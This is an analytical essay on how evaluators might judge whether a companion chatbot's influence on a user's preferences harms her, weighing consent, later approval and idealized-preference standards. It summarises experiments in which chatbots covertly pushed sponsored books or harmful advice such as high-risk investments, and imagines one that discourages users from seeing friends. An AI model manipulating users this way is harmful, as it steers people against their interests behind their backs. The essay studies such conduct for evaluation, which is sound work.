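The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to allow influence only when it is clearly welcome. The system may act only if the outcome scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the user could have. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other can improve on under some of these reward functions without doing worse under others. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's demand for unanimity, but where they leave disputed options unranked, ParetoUD defaults to inaction. It therefore stops a fitness app from nudging a tired woman off the couch, although she would be glad of the nudge once she was moving.

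A tester could turn ParetoUD into a harm criterion by condemning any influence that either the earlier or the later Mara objects to. The chatbot would fail because she objected in January. So would therapy that a patient objected to beforehand but valued afterwards. Using this criterion is itself a value judgement, because it favours people as they already are over people as they might become. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this bias towards inaction or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. The difficulty remains even when the designer knows all of the user's possible preferences and how they change, as their model assumes.

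### Asking people what they want to want

Mara may have preferences about her own preferences, called meta-preferences. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't has one. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that researchers should study meta-preferences, including those people have about how their wants change. They distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

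If the tester asks Mara in January whether she wants to become someone who prefers a chatbot to her friends, and she says no, he can call the shift unwelcome without weighing a loss of 3 against a gain of 5. If someone else downloaded an app hoping to acquire a taste for classical music, and it gave her one, he could call that change welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could also score changes in preferences, which might capture personal autonomy better than their current model does.

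But Mara may have had no opinion in January about a kind of company she had never tried. The chatbot can also change her meta-preferences. By April she may be glad that she changed and not want to change back, so the tester would again have one answer from January and another from April. The economist David George argued that these second-order preferences can still serve as a measure of welfare as long as they do not change along with the first-order ones. A companion chatbot that people talk to every night about the kind of life they want could easily change both.

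It is also unclear why a meta-preference should override other preferences. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is also a choice. If it conflicts with the others, the analyst needs a reason to rank it above them, and using a further choice to settle this would raise the same problem. Deferring to meta-preferences can also lock people into their existing beliefs. Someone who grew up in a closed sect may sincerely want never to doubt its teachings, and a test based on that wish would count a chatbot as manipulating him if it introduced him to the outside world.

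*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a meta-preference for "bounded influence", which limits how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline, both in total over a period and in any single step. Mara's preference for friends over the chatbot went from 3 points in favour to 5 points against, a shift of 8. If the limit were 4, the chatbot would have broken it. But the limit applies regardless of direction, like the penalty for departing from natural shifts, so it would also rule out a move of 8 points towards her friends. *Constructive Alignment* says that large or rapid shifts are especially concerning when they leave the person worse off, but applying that qualification requires W. The limit also needs a common scale, because the 8 points combine January ratings with April ratings.

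### Wants that shrink to fit

People's wants can also change to fit what they can get, without anyone trying to change them. Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, so he no longer has an unsatisfied want even though he still has no grapes.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the same idea to criticise welfare measures based on wants. Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to want little, so a measure of satisfied desires makes them look better off than they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described women in a dry region of India who were malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water, but did not see these conditions as something to protest about until a government programme encouraged them to.

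A preference-satisfaction standard can miss this kind of loss. If Mara wants four close friends and has two, she has half of what she wants. If she comes to want only two, she has all of what she wants, although she has made no new friends. Her ratings may hide a similar loss. The chatbot's rise from 5 to 9 suggests that she found something she enjoys, but her rating of life with friends may have fallen from 8 to 4 because she cancelled a few dinners, her friends stopped calling, and she decided that they had always been rather dull. The chatbot need not have lied to her for this to happen, so a tester who looked only for deception would find nothing wrong.

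But the tester can't discount every preference that has adapted to circumstances. A dancer who ruins her knee and comes to love teaching has adapted her preferences, and few people would say her love of teaching isn't real. Poor people have to adapt more often than rich people, so a tester who distrusts adapted preferences will overrule them more often. Skwire made much the same complaint about Akerlof and Shiller.

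Elster distinguished changes in wants by how they came about, contrasting wants that shrink without the person noticing with wants she deliberately reshapes to suit her situation. Sen and Nussbaum looked instead at what people are able to do and be, which requires a standard beyond their wants. Elster's approach needs no such standard, but the tester has to know how Mara came to her new opinion of her friends, which even Mara may not know.

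He could try giving her back the option she lost. Suppose her friends start inviting her again and the chatbot encourages her to go. If she then wants to see them, her low rating in April probably reflected a lack of invitations. If she still prefers to stay in, she may have lost a taste for company and be worse off for it, or she may have discovered that she never liked those dinners much.

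## The "as judged by themselves" standard and later endorsement

The tester could ask Mara whether the chatbot has made her better off, instead of comparing what she wanted in January with what she wants in April. This is close to the "as judged by themselves" standard that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set for nudges in their 2008 book *Nudge*. When critics accused the two of thinking they knew what was best for everyone, Thaler replied that they only wanted to reduce "what people would themselves call errors".

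The phrase doesn't specify when Mara should judge her life or what she should know when she does. The economist Robert Sugden pressed Sunstein on its meaning in an exchange in the *International Review of Economics*.

### Sugden's two readings

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves". On one reading, a person's own judgement is the one she would reach with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, which makes this an informed-preference standard. Sugden complains that people who apply this standard have no independent way to tell which choices are errors. His example is a passage in *Nudge* where Thaler and Sunstein describe the health risks of obesity and conclude that many Americans can't be choosing the best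 diet for themselves. They infer a mistake from those people's weight without identifying one in their reasoning. Sugden calls the argument "straightforwardly paternalistic", though he takes no position on whether paternalism is wrong.

On the other reading, the person already believes she is failing to do what she thinks best. Thaler once put out a bowl of cashew nuts before a dinner party, saw his guests spoiling their appetites and took it to the kitchen. The guests thanked him. Sugden agrees that they wanted what Thaler had nudged them towards, but he doubts that many people see their own habits this way. He imagines Jane, who is seriously overweight and usually takes cream cake in the cafeteria, although she knows what dieticians advise.

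Sugden drafts eight explanations for choosing cake that Jane might tick on a questionnaire. One is that she comes in resolved not to have cake and can't resist it. Others are that she doesn't much want to live to a great age, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, and that the experts are always changing their minds. A psychologist could suspect a bias behind any of these, but Jane admits a failing only if she ticks the one about temptation. If she ticks a different one, a nudge towards fruit doesn't correct anything she would call an error.

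Users of companion chatbots may differ in the same way. Someone who keeps meaning to log off at eleven but never does would probably thank a designer who helped, while Mara, who rates the chatbot 9 out of 10, probably wouldn't.

### Sunstein's reply and the health plans

In his reply, *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein distinguished three classes of cases. In one, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps satisfy them. A man with heart disease wants to take his medicines but forgets, and he is very glad when his doctor starts texting him reminders. In another, people know they have a self-control problem, like the smoker who wishes he had never started and finally quits because he can't bear the pictures on the packets. To show that such people are common, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70% said they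 did.

In the remaining cases, the nudge itself produces the preference. Sunstein imagines a woman whose default health insurance is a Bronze plan, which is cheap but covers less and leaves her to pay more of her bills before the insurer contributes. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world where her default is a Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, she prefers Gold and again has no interest in switching. Whichever default the planner sets, she will say that she is better off with it, so both defaults meet the criterion. Sunstein concedes that there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis" here, meaning an inquiry into which plan actually serves her welfare. A tester who adopted the criterion to avoid choosing a W would therefore still have to choose one in these cases.

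Sunstein thinks the criterion is still useful in such cases because it rules out nudges that leave people unhappy with the result. In another of his examples, a woman who enjoys high-calorie lunches starts choosing salad after her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and she likes it. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. But he acknowledges that this may not be very reassuring if planners can change what people like, and he quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

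He also says that he and Thaler wrote the phrase to limit what paternalists may do, not to escape the charge of paternalism. They accept a weak paternalism, like that of a satnav picking the route to a destination the driver has chosen.

### Sugden's rejoinder

In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), Sugden accepted that the criterion works when people have stable preferences and the nudge only informs or reminds them. He was less impressed by the survey, because it asked about any issue of self-control, large or small, in any part of life, and opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He suggested counting how many people use tools that restrain them. According to a news report, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a panic button that locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. But this figure doesn't show how many users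 want to stop gambling, since a gambler can want to stop and still not press the button.

Sugden's more serious point concerned preferences that the nudge produces. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing what he stands to lose without it, and Thomas agrees. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he stood to lose by having it, Thomas would have refused. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden imagines that, shortly before the operation, Thomas looks at a medical website that presents the choice the other way round, and now wishes he had refused. On this view, the doctor never gave him a lasting new preference. Thomas's judgement depends on how someone last described the options to him, so the tester needs a further reason to trust one of his answers over another.

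Sunstein's examples show that people's own judgement is a workable standard when they had a settled aim and the influence served it. They also show that the standard can rule out an influence that people come to resent, even when it doesn't determine which of two influences that people would welcome is better. Sugden's reply shows that when a person says they are content after an influence, that may be one of several answers they would give in different settings. If Mara gave her 9 out of 10 at the end of a pleasant conversation with the chatbot, she might give a 6 over lunch with an old friend.

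### When to ask, and what

A tester using the criterion must therefore decide what to ask and when to ask it. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), Pettigrew points out that someone can be glad she made a choice but not glad that somebody nudged her into it, because she would rather make her own decisions, even if some are mistakes. The tester should ask Mara whether she is glad to spend her evenings as she does, and separately whether she is glad that the chatbot influenced her to do so.

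He could ask her before the first conversation, when the chatbot has had no chance to shape her answer. But she may not be able to imagine what months of such company are like. And if he describes the planned influence in enough detail for her to consent to it, he may weaken the influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a campaign chatbot that argued about a policy. Telling people about the chatbot's purpose and practices reduced its persuasive effect by 6.83 points, compared with a notice that left this information out.

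Just after a conversation, Mara can report how it felt while the details are fresh. But this is also when people are most likely to change their opinions to fit what they have done, which psychologists call dissonance reduction. Mara may have done this when she decided that her friends were dull. People may even defend choices they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of texts and explain their preferences, and on some trials presented the text a participant had rejected as the one she had chosen. In earlier experiments of this kind, many people missed the swap and gave reasons for "their" choice.

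*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) shows another limit of asking at this point. Participants rated their AI agent for helpfulness, informativeness and soundness before the researchers explained the experiment and told them which choices were best. They therefore rated the agent without knowing what it was for.

The tester can then disclose the system's aim and tactics and ask Mara again, to find out whether her approval depended on not knowing about them. She may resent having been steered even if it did her no harm, or say what she thinks the tester wants to hear. Disclosure can also change what people remember thinking. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) therefore revealed the chatbot's strategies in stages during interviews, to record participants' original impressions first.

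Weeks later, the mood of the conversation has worn off and the user can see some of its consequences. Someone who moved her savings on a chatbot's advice will know what happened to them. But Mara may remember January as lonelier than it was and credit the chatbot with an improvement that didn't happen. The tester can check this only if he kept her January answers. If she thinks of the chatbot as a friend, she may feel that criticising it is disloyal. And if she still talks to it every night, it is still influencing her, however long the tester waits.

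### Consent beforehand and approval afterwards

If a tester has one answer from before the influence and one from after it, they can combine in four ways.

| | Glad afterwards | Regrets it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed beforehand** | A smoker asks a chatbot to help him quit, and is glad he did | A man asks a chatbot to talk him into leaving his job, and later wishes he had stayed |
| **Did not agree beforehand** | Mara did not want to lose interest in her friends, but likes her new evenings | A shopper never agreed to be steered towards a sponsored product, and wants his money back |

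The man who left his job asked for the influence, so it would be odd to call it manipulation merely because he regrets the result. He may regret it because his new firm went bankrupt, which nobody could have foreseen, or because he dislikes working from home, which he could hardly have known without trying it. But if he learns that the chatbot's operator earned a commission from the new employer, his earlier consent counts for less, because he agreed to hear arguments, not a concealed sales pitch. To interpret his regret, the tester has to find out what the man learned between his two answers.

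Mara's combination is harder to interpret because it fits both growth and capture. Sunstein gives a benign case of a driver who liked to talk on his phone at the wheel until vivid warnings put him off. Now the driver can't imagine why anyone would do it. He can also point to the danger of a crash, which drivers who still do it could check for themselves. Mara may have no reason to give except that she likes the chatbot.

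The philosopher L. A. Paul calls changes of this kind transformative experiences. In *Transformative Experience* (2024), Villiger summarises Paul's view that an experience can teach us something we could not have learned without it and can also change our point of view. Becoming a parent is the usual example. If Paul is right, neither of Mara's answers comes from a neutral judge, because in January she didn't know what the new life would be like, and by April she had the tastes that go with it. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein conclude that the criterion is indeterminate for such decisions, since people might be happy with their choices either way. They suggest that inquiring directly into welfare might settle the matter, though they acknowledge serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

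Pettigrew adapts a starker example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman to show why later gladness can be a poor guide. A woman who wants a baby has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will probably come to love her child so much that she would not swap it for any other, and will be glad she went ahead. Her future gladness is still a bad reason not to wait. Nobody has manipulated her, so later approval can be a poor guide even without manipulation.

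An obvious repair is to give both the earlier and the later self a veto, as ParetoUD does, but Pettigrew shows that approval from both is not enough. He imagines a man who rates life with a child at 128 and life without one at 120. If the man adopts, his ratings will drop to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting seems a mistake because it leads to a life he will hardly value. A chatbot might similarly affect a user who wanted its company from the start and still prefers it to the alternatives, but now finds everything rather dreary.

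Pettigrew's own answer is to take a weighted average of different selves' preferences. He developed it in a book he wrote after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child, as he says in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of them all. She owes each self at least some weight, unless she finds its values morally abhorrent. She may owe extra weight to a self who will bear most of the consequences, and she may give less to one in whom she barely recognises herself.

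With three-quarters of the weight on the present self, the average for adopting in the example above is ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, because the man's ratings would not change, so Pettigrew's test forbids a nudge to adopt. The result is more surprising for a man who prefers staying childless by 12 to 8, but would prefer being a parent by 128 to 4 if he became one. Adopting then averages ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. The test therefore allows the government to nudge him to adopt, although Pettigrew introduces the case as one where such a nudge seems illegitimate. The test would forbid the nudge only if his present self had more than about 97% of the weight.

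These sums need a common scale for both selves, which the tester doesn't have for Mara. They also show that giving the later self a small weight is no safeguard if the system can make that self enthusiastic enough.

### Influence that produces its own approval

Suppose two companion chatbots talk users out of seeing their friends. One does it clumsily, by complaining and sulking, and 30% of its users later say they are glad of its influence. The other is charming, and 95% of its users say they are glad. The charming chatbot is nearly harmless if judged by later endorsement, although its users have lost just as many friends.

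A defender of the criterion could answer that the charming chatbot really is better, because its users have pleasant evenings and the other chatbot's users don't. This is partly right, and it would be strange for W to ignore those evenings. But the score would be just as high if the evenings were dull and the users had merely come to want nothing better.

Regret is more informative than approval here. If many users regret a system's influence even though it has every incentive to please them, something has probably gone wrong. A tester could therefore count widespread regret against a system without counting widespread approval in its favour. The criterion would still miss manipulation by a system charming enough that users approve of its influence.

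### Approval that survives disclosure

To catch the charming assistant, the tester could tell its users everything. He could show Mara the company's instructions to discourage her from logging off, the messages that followed them, and the record of her cancelled dinners. If she still approves, her approval can't depend on ignorance of these facts, so it is better evidence than a rating she gives in the app. Several experiments have told participants an AI system's aim and then measured their reactions, though few measured regret.

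The closest study is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to push sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than one in four of this group noticed any bias. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

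Before the reveal, between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book, with no significant difference between groups. Afterwards, the share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, so on balance roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book changed their mind. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants largely stood by the choices the chatbot had talked them into.

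That may be too favorable to the chatbot. Roughly two-thirds of participants had already taken the dollar, so they had no book to give up. The figures also include people whose books were not sponsored and who had less to regret. Pettigrew's distinction between the choice and the nudge would also suggest that a reader can keep a free novel while resenting how she came to pick it.

But some of the regret may come from the disclosure rather than the influence. In another group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. This had little effect on what people chose (26.8% took a sponsored book, not significantly more than with the search page), yet the share who kept their book still fell by 3.2 points after the reveal. If that drop is the effect of learning that a chatbot had a commercial purpose, persuasion itself accounts for only about 2 of the 5 points in the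 persuasion groups. Sugden's point about Thomas applies here too, since a debriefing about manipulation is another frame in which people judge their choices.

The form of the disclosure also matters. One of the persuasion groups received a warning at the start and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored one. The share who kept their book fell by 5 points after the debriefing, as it did among people who had seen no labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels identified the sponsored products but did not make people recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. A tester who treated the labels as full disclosure would have overestimated how many people keep their choice once fully informed.

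People's opinion of a system can also change without any change in how it has affected them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this result for a chatbot that took participants' side over a personal issue they had raised. After a warning, someone may trust such a chatbot less and still believe what it told her about a quarrel.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested disclosure during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and it secretly pushed them towards something harmful, such as high-risk investments. For about half of them, an interface flagged the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims. Participants who saw the flags moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was pushing, while those who didn't moved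 15.3. The researchers then revealed the hidden aim to everyone and asked them to rate the advice again, including whether they planned to act on it. Ratings fell in both groups. On three of the five questions, they fell more sharply among people who had seen no flags, as one would expect if some of their approval had depended on not knowing the chatbot's aim.

But these participants still rated the advice more favourably than the others did on all five questions, by a third to a half of a standard deviation, although everyone now knew about the hidden aim. The groups also differed in other ways, since one had seen the tactics pointed out as they happened. Still, Smith and colleagues' result fits the suspicion that approval people form before learning of a hidden aim can persist after they learn of it. If so, approval after disclosure still partly reflects the influence that the tester wanted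 to remove.

Other studies have used weaker measures of later endorsement. After revealing the chatbot's aim, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) asked participants whether that aim was morally wrong, but someone can condemn the aim and still be glad of the advice. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants learned that some of the AI models had a political slant and could then ask the researchers to delete their data. Nobody did, but this is weak evidence that they approved, since leaving the data in place took no effort.

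A better test would randomise when people learn the truth, and would give a similar debriefing to a comparison group whose chatbot had not tried to influence them. It would also ask everyone again some weeks later. Neither the book experiment nor the advice experiment did this, since each took half an hour or less. A tester could then estimate how much approval depends on concealment and how much regret the debriefing creates.

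Mara's case would still be hard for him to judge if she read everything he showed her and said that she already knew and would do it all again. Her answer would be good evidence that the chatbot had not won her over by hiding what it was doing. But disclosure would not restore the preferences she had in January, and she would be answering after she had stopped minding that she sees her friends once a month.

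## Informed and idealized preferences

The tester could use Mara's informed, or idealized, preference instead of choosing between her January and April answers. Several philosophers have argued that a person's good consists in what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. W is then higher for whichever life a better-informed Mara would prefer.

The view is attractive because it explains what is wrong with desires based on ordinary mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, unaware that it is a robot that feels nothing. We can fault both desires by pointing to a fact, without appealing to any value the person doesn't hold. Loughran, in *Three Rival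 Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*, traces the view to the intuitions that information generally improves what people want and that nothing is good for a person unless it connects with something that moves her. A list of goods that applied to Mara whatever she wanted would lack that connection.

### Brandt's version and Railton's

Richard Brandt published one of the best-known versions in 1979. Murphy (1999) quotes his definition of a rational desire as one that would survive, or arise from, careful "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person confronts her desires with the relevant information, clearly and repeatedly, and sees which of them remain, without anyone advising her. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. The thought of leaving Harvard appals the professor, but he would otherwise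 prefer the new post. If that feeling would fade after he had faced the facts often enough, Brandt's test favours Los Angeles.

Peter Railton added a step in 1986. In the definition that Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Let A be the actual person and A+ the same person after the improvement. Applied to a person's good, the two versions are roughly:

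Brandt: x is good for A if and only if A+ wants x.

Railton: x is good for A if and only if A+ wants A to want x.

Suppose a tourist is lost and would like a map. Her fully informed self knows every street and has no use for one, so Brandt's version, read literally, implies that a map would do her no good. On Railton's version, A+ considers what someone lost should want and recommends the map. Considering what A should want also helps when A and A+ have different tastes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving difficult theorems. That enjoyment is little guide to what would make the labourer's life go well. Because A+ advises A, Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

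### Whether the tester can rig the answer

A tester who already believes that Mara should see more of her friends could describe A+ in whatever way produces that answer. The philosopher David Enoch raised a general form of this worry in 2005. As Sobel reports the argument, we charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to match the actual time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a charged watch would be no better than a flat one. Likewise, if things are good for a person because she wants them, it is unclear why anyone should correct her wants first. Enoch concludes that the correction is ad hoc unless it is meant to track a good that doesn't depend on what she wants.

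Sobel replies that information shows people what they are choosing. Someone who wants a thing because she misunderstands it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing as it is. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, and they can do this without knowing or caring which flavour she will prefer.

A chatbot tester could copy this safeguard by publishing what he will tell users, and how, before he sees any of their answers, so that he can't keep adjusting A+ until she agrees with him. But he still has to choose a procedure, and if the main objections to idealized preferences are right, different procedures can produce different versions of A+.

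### The same facts in different words

Brandt wanted people to have the facts before them as vividly as possible. Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, that these may lead a person to different preferences, and that none of them is ideal.

For example, a tester could tell Mara that she meets friends 36 fewer times a year because of the chatbot, and that it keeps her company on more than 300 nights a year when she would otherwise be home alone. Both statements are true, but he must still decide which to say first, and whether to illustrate them with a graph of her declining number of meetings with friends or a recording of her laughing at the chatbot's jokes.

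He can find out how much this matters by trying several presentations. If Mara prefers the same life each time, the objection doesn't affect her case. If her preference changes, he could accept only preferences that stay the same under every fair presentation, much as Bernheim and Rangel accept only undisputed choices. He would then have no verdict on people whose preferences depend on the presentation, and he would still have to decide which presentations were fair.

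### Comparing lives from the inside

Full information includes knowing what each life would feel like to the person living it. In a 1994 paper, Sobel doubted that anyone could know this about all the lives open to her. In his example, someone who had sampled many possible first kisses could no longer experience the next one as a person who had never kissed anyone would.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways around this problem that Sobel considers. A+ could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but she would bring memories to each life that its owner wouldn't have. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but her judgements at different times might conflict, and she would need some way to combine them.

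Rosati also thinks some lives can be appreciated only by different kinds of people. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Living either life would develop some sensibilities and stifle others, whereas tasting licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's taste for peach. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

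Gwern replies that the argument demands too much, because it requires that A+ never make a mistake. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and a rough comparison may be enough. A commenter on the post adds that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. These replies seem right about most choices a tester will meet. Mara only has to imagine two lives that she has already tried, rather than every life open to her.

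But a small version of Sobel's problem remains even for her. After three months with a chatbot that is always available and never seems bored, she will experience dinner with her friends differently from someone who had never used one. Her April impression of the dinner may be vivid and accurate, but it isn't an impression of the evenings she would have had without the chatbot.

### Why Mara should listen to her improved self

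Even if A+ is possible and wants Mara to see her friends, Mara might reply that A+ isn't her. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that A+ may care about other things. For instance, to understand how it feels to have a friend who freely points out one's faults, A+ must be able to empathise with that friend. If the actual person lacks empathy, she may not be moved by A+'s concern. Norlin compares the actual person to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

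Sobel thinks people defer to better-informed judges without feeling alienated. For example, a visitor who asks locals with similar tastes where to eat doesn't think their advice threatens her identity. This is a good answer when the information serves an aim the person already has, such as a decent dinner, but less good when informing her has given A+ new aims. Rosati also argues that full-information accounts tie a person to her current motives and so leave out her ideals about what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds by treating those ideals as part of her motives. Mara's informed self could then take into account that she wants to be a loyal friend, provided she still wants to be one.

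Shemmer raises the further problem of what A+ should aim at when she advises A. If A+ wanted leisure for herself and hard work for A, we would suspect her of malice rather than conclude that hard work was good for A. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent to someone means promoting her wellbeing, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Having A+ leave out whatever A wouldn't enjoy, such as a fine wine she hasn't learned to appreciate, doesn't work either, because it assumes that enjoyment is what makes things good for A.

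Shemmer therefore suggests a minimal requirement based on autonomy. A+ may give advice only if someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust could see its justification. He illustrates this with an informed self who converts to a religion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The informed self wants his actual self to convert too, but may not advise it, because converting would be unreasonable for the actual self. By the same reasoning, an informed Mara who had developed a passion for dinner parties couldn't recommend them on the basis of that passion alone. She could recommend calling a friend if the actual Mara had stopped calling because she wrongly believed that the friend disliked her.

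### The rational agent inside

A+ is a hypothetical person, but behavioural economists often write as if she already existed inside the actual one. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this assumption in 2016. In Sunstein's summary, their target is the idea of an "inner rational agent" whose stable preferences don't depend on context, and who can act on the world only through an outer shell of biases. On this view, an economist who corrects for the biases recovers what the person wanted all along. The critics say the view has no adequate basis in psychology.

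A preference can depend on context without any mistake in reasoning. If a cafeteria puts the fruit in front, even a customer who makes no errors may take fruit because she is busy and likes it well enough. Correcting for errors doesn't reveal which dessert she prefers regardless of the display, since she may have no such preference. Similarly, Mara may prefer the chatbot after a tiring day and her friends after a good one, without being mistaken on either evening.

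Sunstein replies that in many standard cases a nudge changes what uninformed or biased people choose and leaves other people's choices unchanged. In such cases an informed preference does seem to exist, and a planner can look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. The critique of the inner agent is strongest against a tester who claims to have discovered what Mara really wants. It has less force against Brandt, who allowed that confronting the facts could produce new desires. But if the procedure helps to produce her preference, the tester has to defend the procedure and can't say that he merely uncovered the preference.

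### How a study could approximate the standard

No study can supply full information, so a tester can only partly improve what people know or how they think. The simplest way is to correct false beliefs and ask again. This goes further than telling Mara about the chatbot's aims, because she may also be wrong about her friends, or about how hard it is to revive a friendship after a year. The tester's values affect which beliefs he checks. If he tells her about the risks of isolation but not how many friendships end unhappily anyway, his selection can be slanted even if everything he says is true. He also has to decide what counts as false. Mara may say that the chatbot cares about her, and he can't correct this without taking a position on what caring is.

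He could leave more of the thinking to users by giving them balanced material and time to discuss it. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. A panel of companion-chatbot users could do the same, though the majority could still outvote Mara. Someone would also have to choose the experts and decide what balance means. If the evidence strongly favoured one side, giving each side equal space would mislead the panel.

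An adviser who knows Mara and shares her values could consider her particular case. This comes close to Shemmer's requirement, because the adviser can check whether a recommendation would make sense to someone Mara trusts. But it is hard to decide who the adviser should be. In January Mara might have named her oldest friend, who has an interest in seeing her more often. In April she might name the chatbot. A tester who rejects the chatbot because it influenced her has already judged that influence, but accepting it would let the system being tested evaluate itself.

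Finally, a tester could collect people's answers before and after they deliberate, then train a model to predict what other users would say after reflection. The model would be cheap enough to run on millions of conversations, but its predictions would depend on every choice made in setting up the original deliberation. It would also be least accurate for unusual people, because they differ most from the people it learned from. If it predicts that Mara would regret her evenings because most people in the training data did, and she says that she doesn't, the tester has to decide whether the model is wrong or she hasn't reflected enough. Always assuming that the user hasn't reflected enough would make the predictions impossible to refute.

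Sunstein suggests looking at informed choosers, which avoids some of this work because those people have informed themselves. The tester could check whether users who understand how companion chatbots keep them coming back still talk to one every night. But people who study a product before using it may differ from Mara in other ways too. They may be less lonely, for instance, and need a chatbot less.

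### Two informed Maras

Suppose the tester tries two of these improvements on Mara in April. In the first, he corrects her beliefs by showing her how the company keeps users talking, what happened to her diary, and a message from a friend who misses her. In the second, he gives her the same facts and also persuades her to spend a month of evenings with her friends, so that she isn't comparing a fresh experience with a fading one. After each, she scores both lives out of ten. These scores are also invented.

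| | Life with friends | Life with the chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara in April, before either | 4 | 9 | Gain of 5 |
| After the facts | 5 | 8 | Gain of 3 |
| After the facts and a month with friends | 8 | 6 | Loss of 2 |

Both informed Maras have true beliefs and reason well, yet they disagree about whether the chatbot harmed her. Sobel says that what a life feels like is one of the facts about it, which supports counting the month with friends as information. But that month may give Mara a taste for being with friends, just as three months with the chatbot gave her a taste for the chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot could instead propose a month with an improved version and argue that this also counts as information.

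Railton's question can lead to a third answer. The Mara who has spent the month with her friends may remember dreading the first few dinners. If asked what she would want her April self to want, she might recommend a quiet evening with one old friend, even though she now enjoys large dinners.

With many users, the tester could find out how much their preferences depend on the order. He could give half of them a month with friends followed by a month with the chatbot, and the other half the reverse. If both groups ended up preferring the same life, that would be good evidence of an informed preference that the procedure hadn't created. If most people preferred whichever life they had lived last, more information of this kind wouldn't settle the matter, and he would have to choose which month came last for them.

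### Reflection in AI developers' rules

AI companies face the same choice when they write rules for how their models should treat users. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The constitution treats the case differently if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in her interest. It also allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

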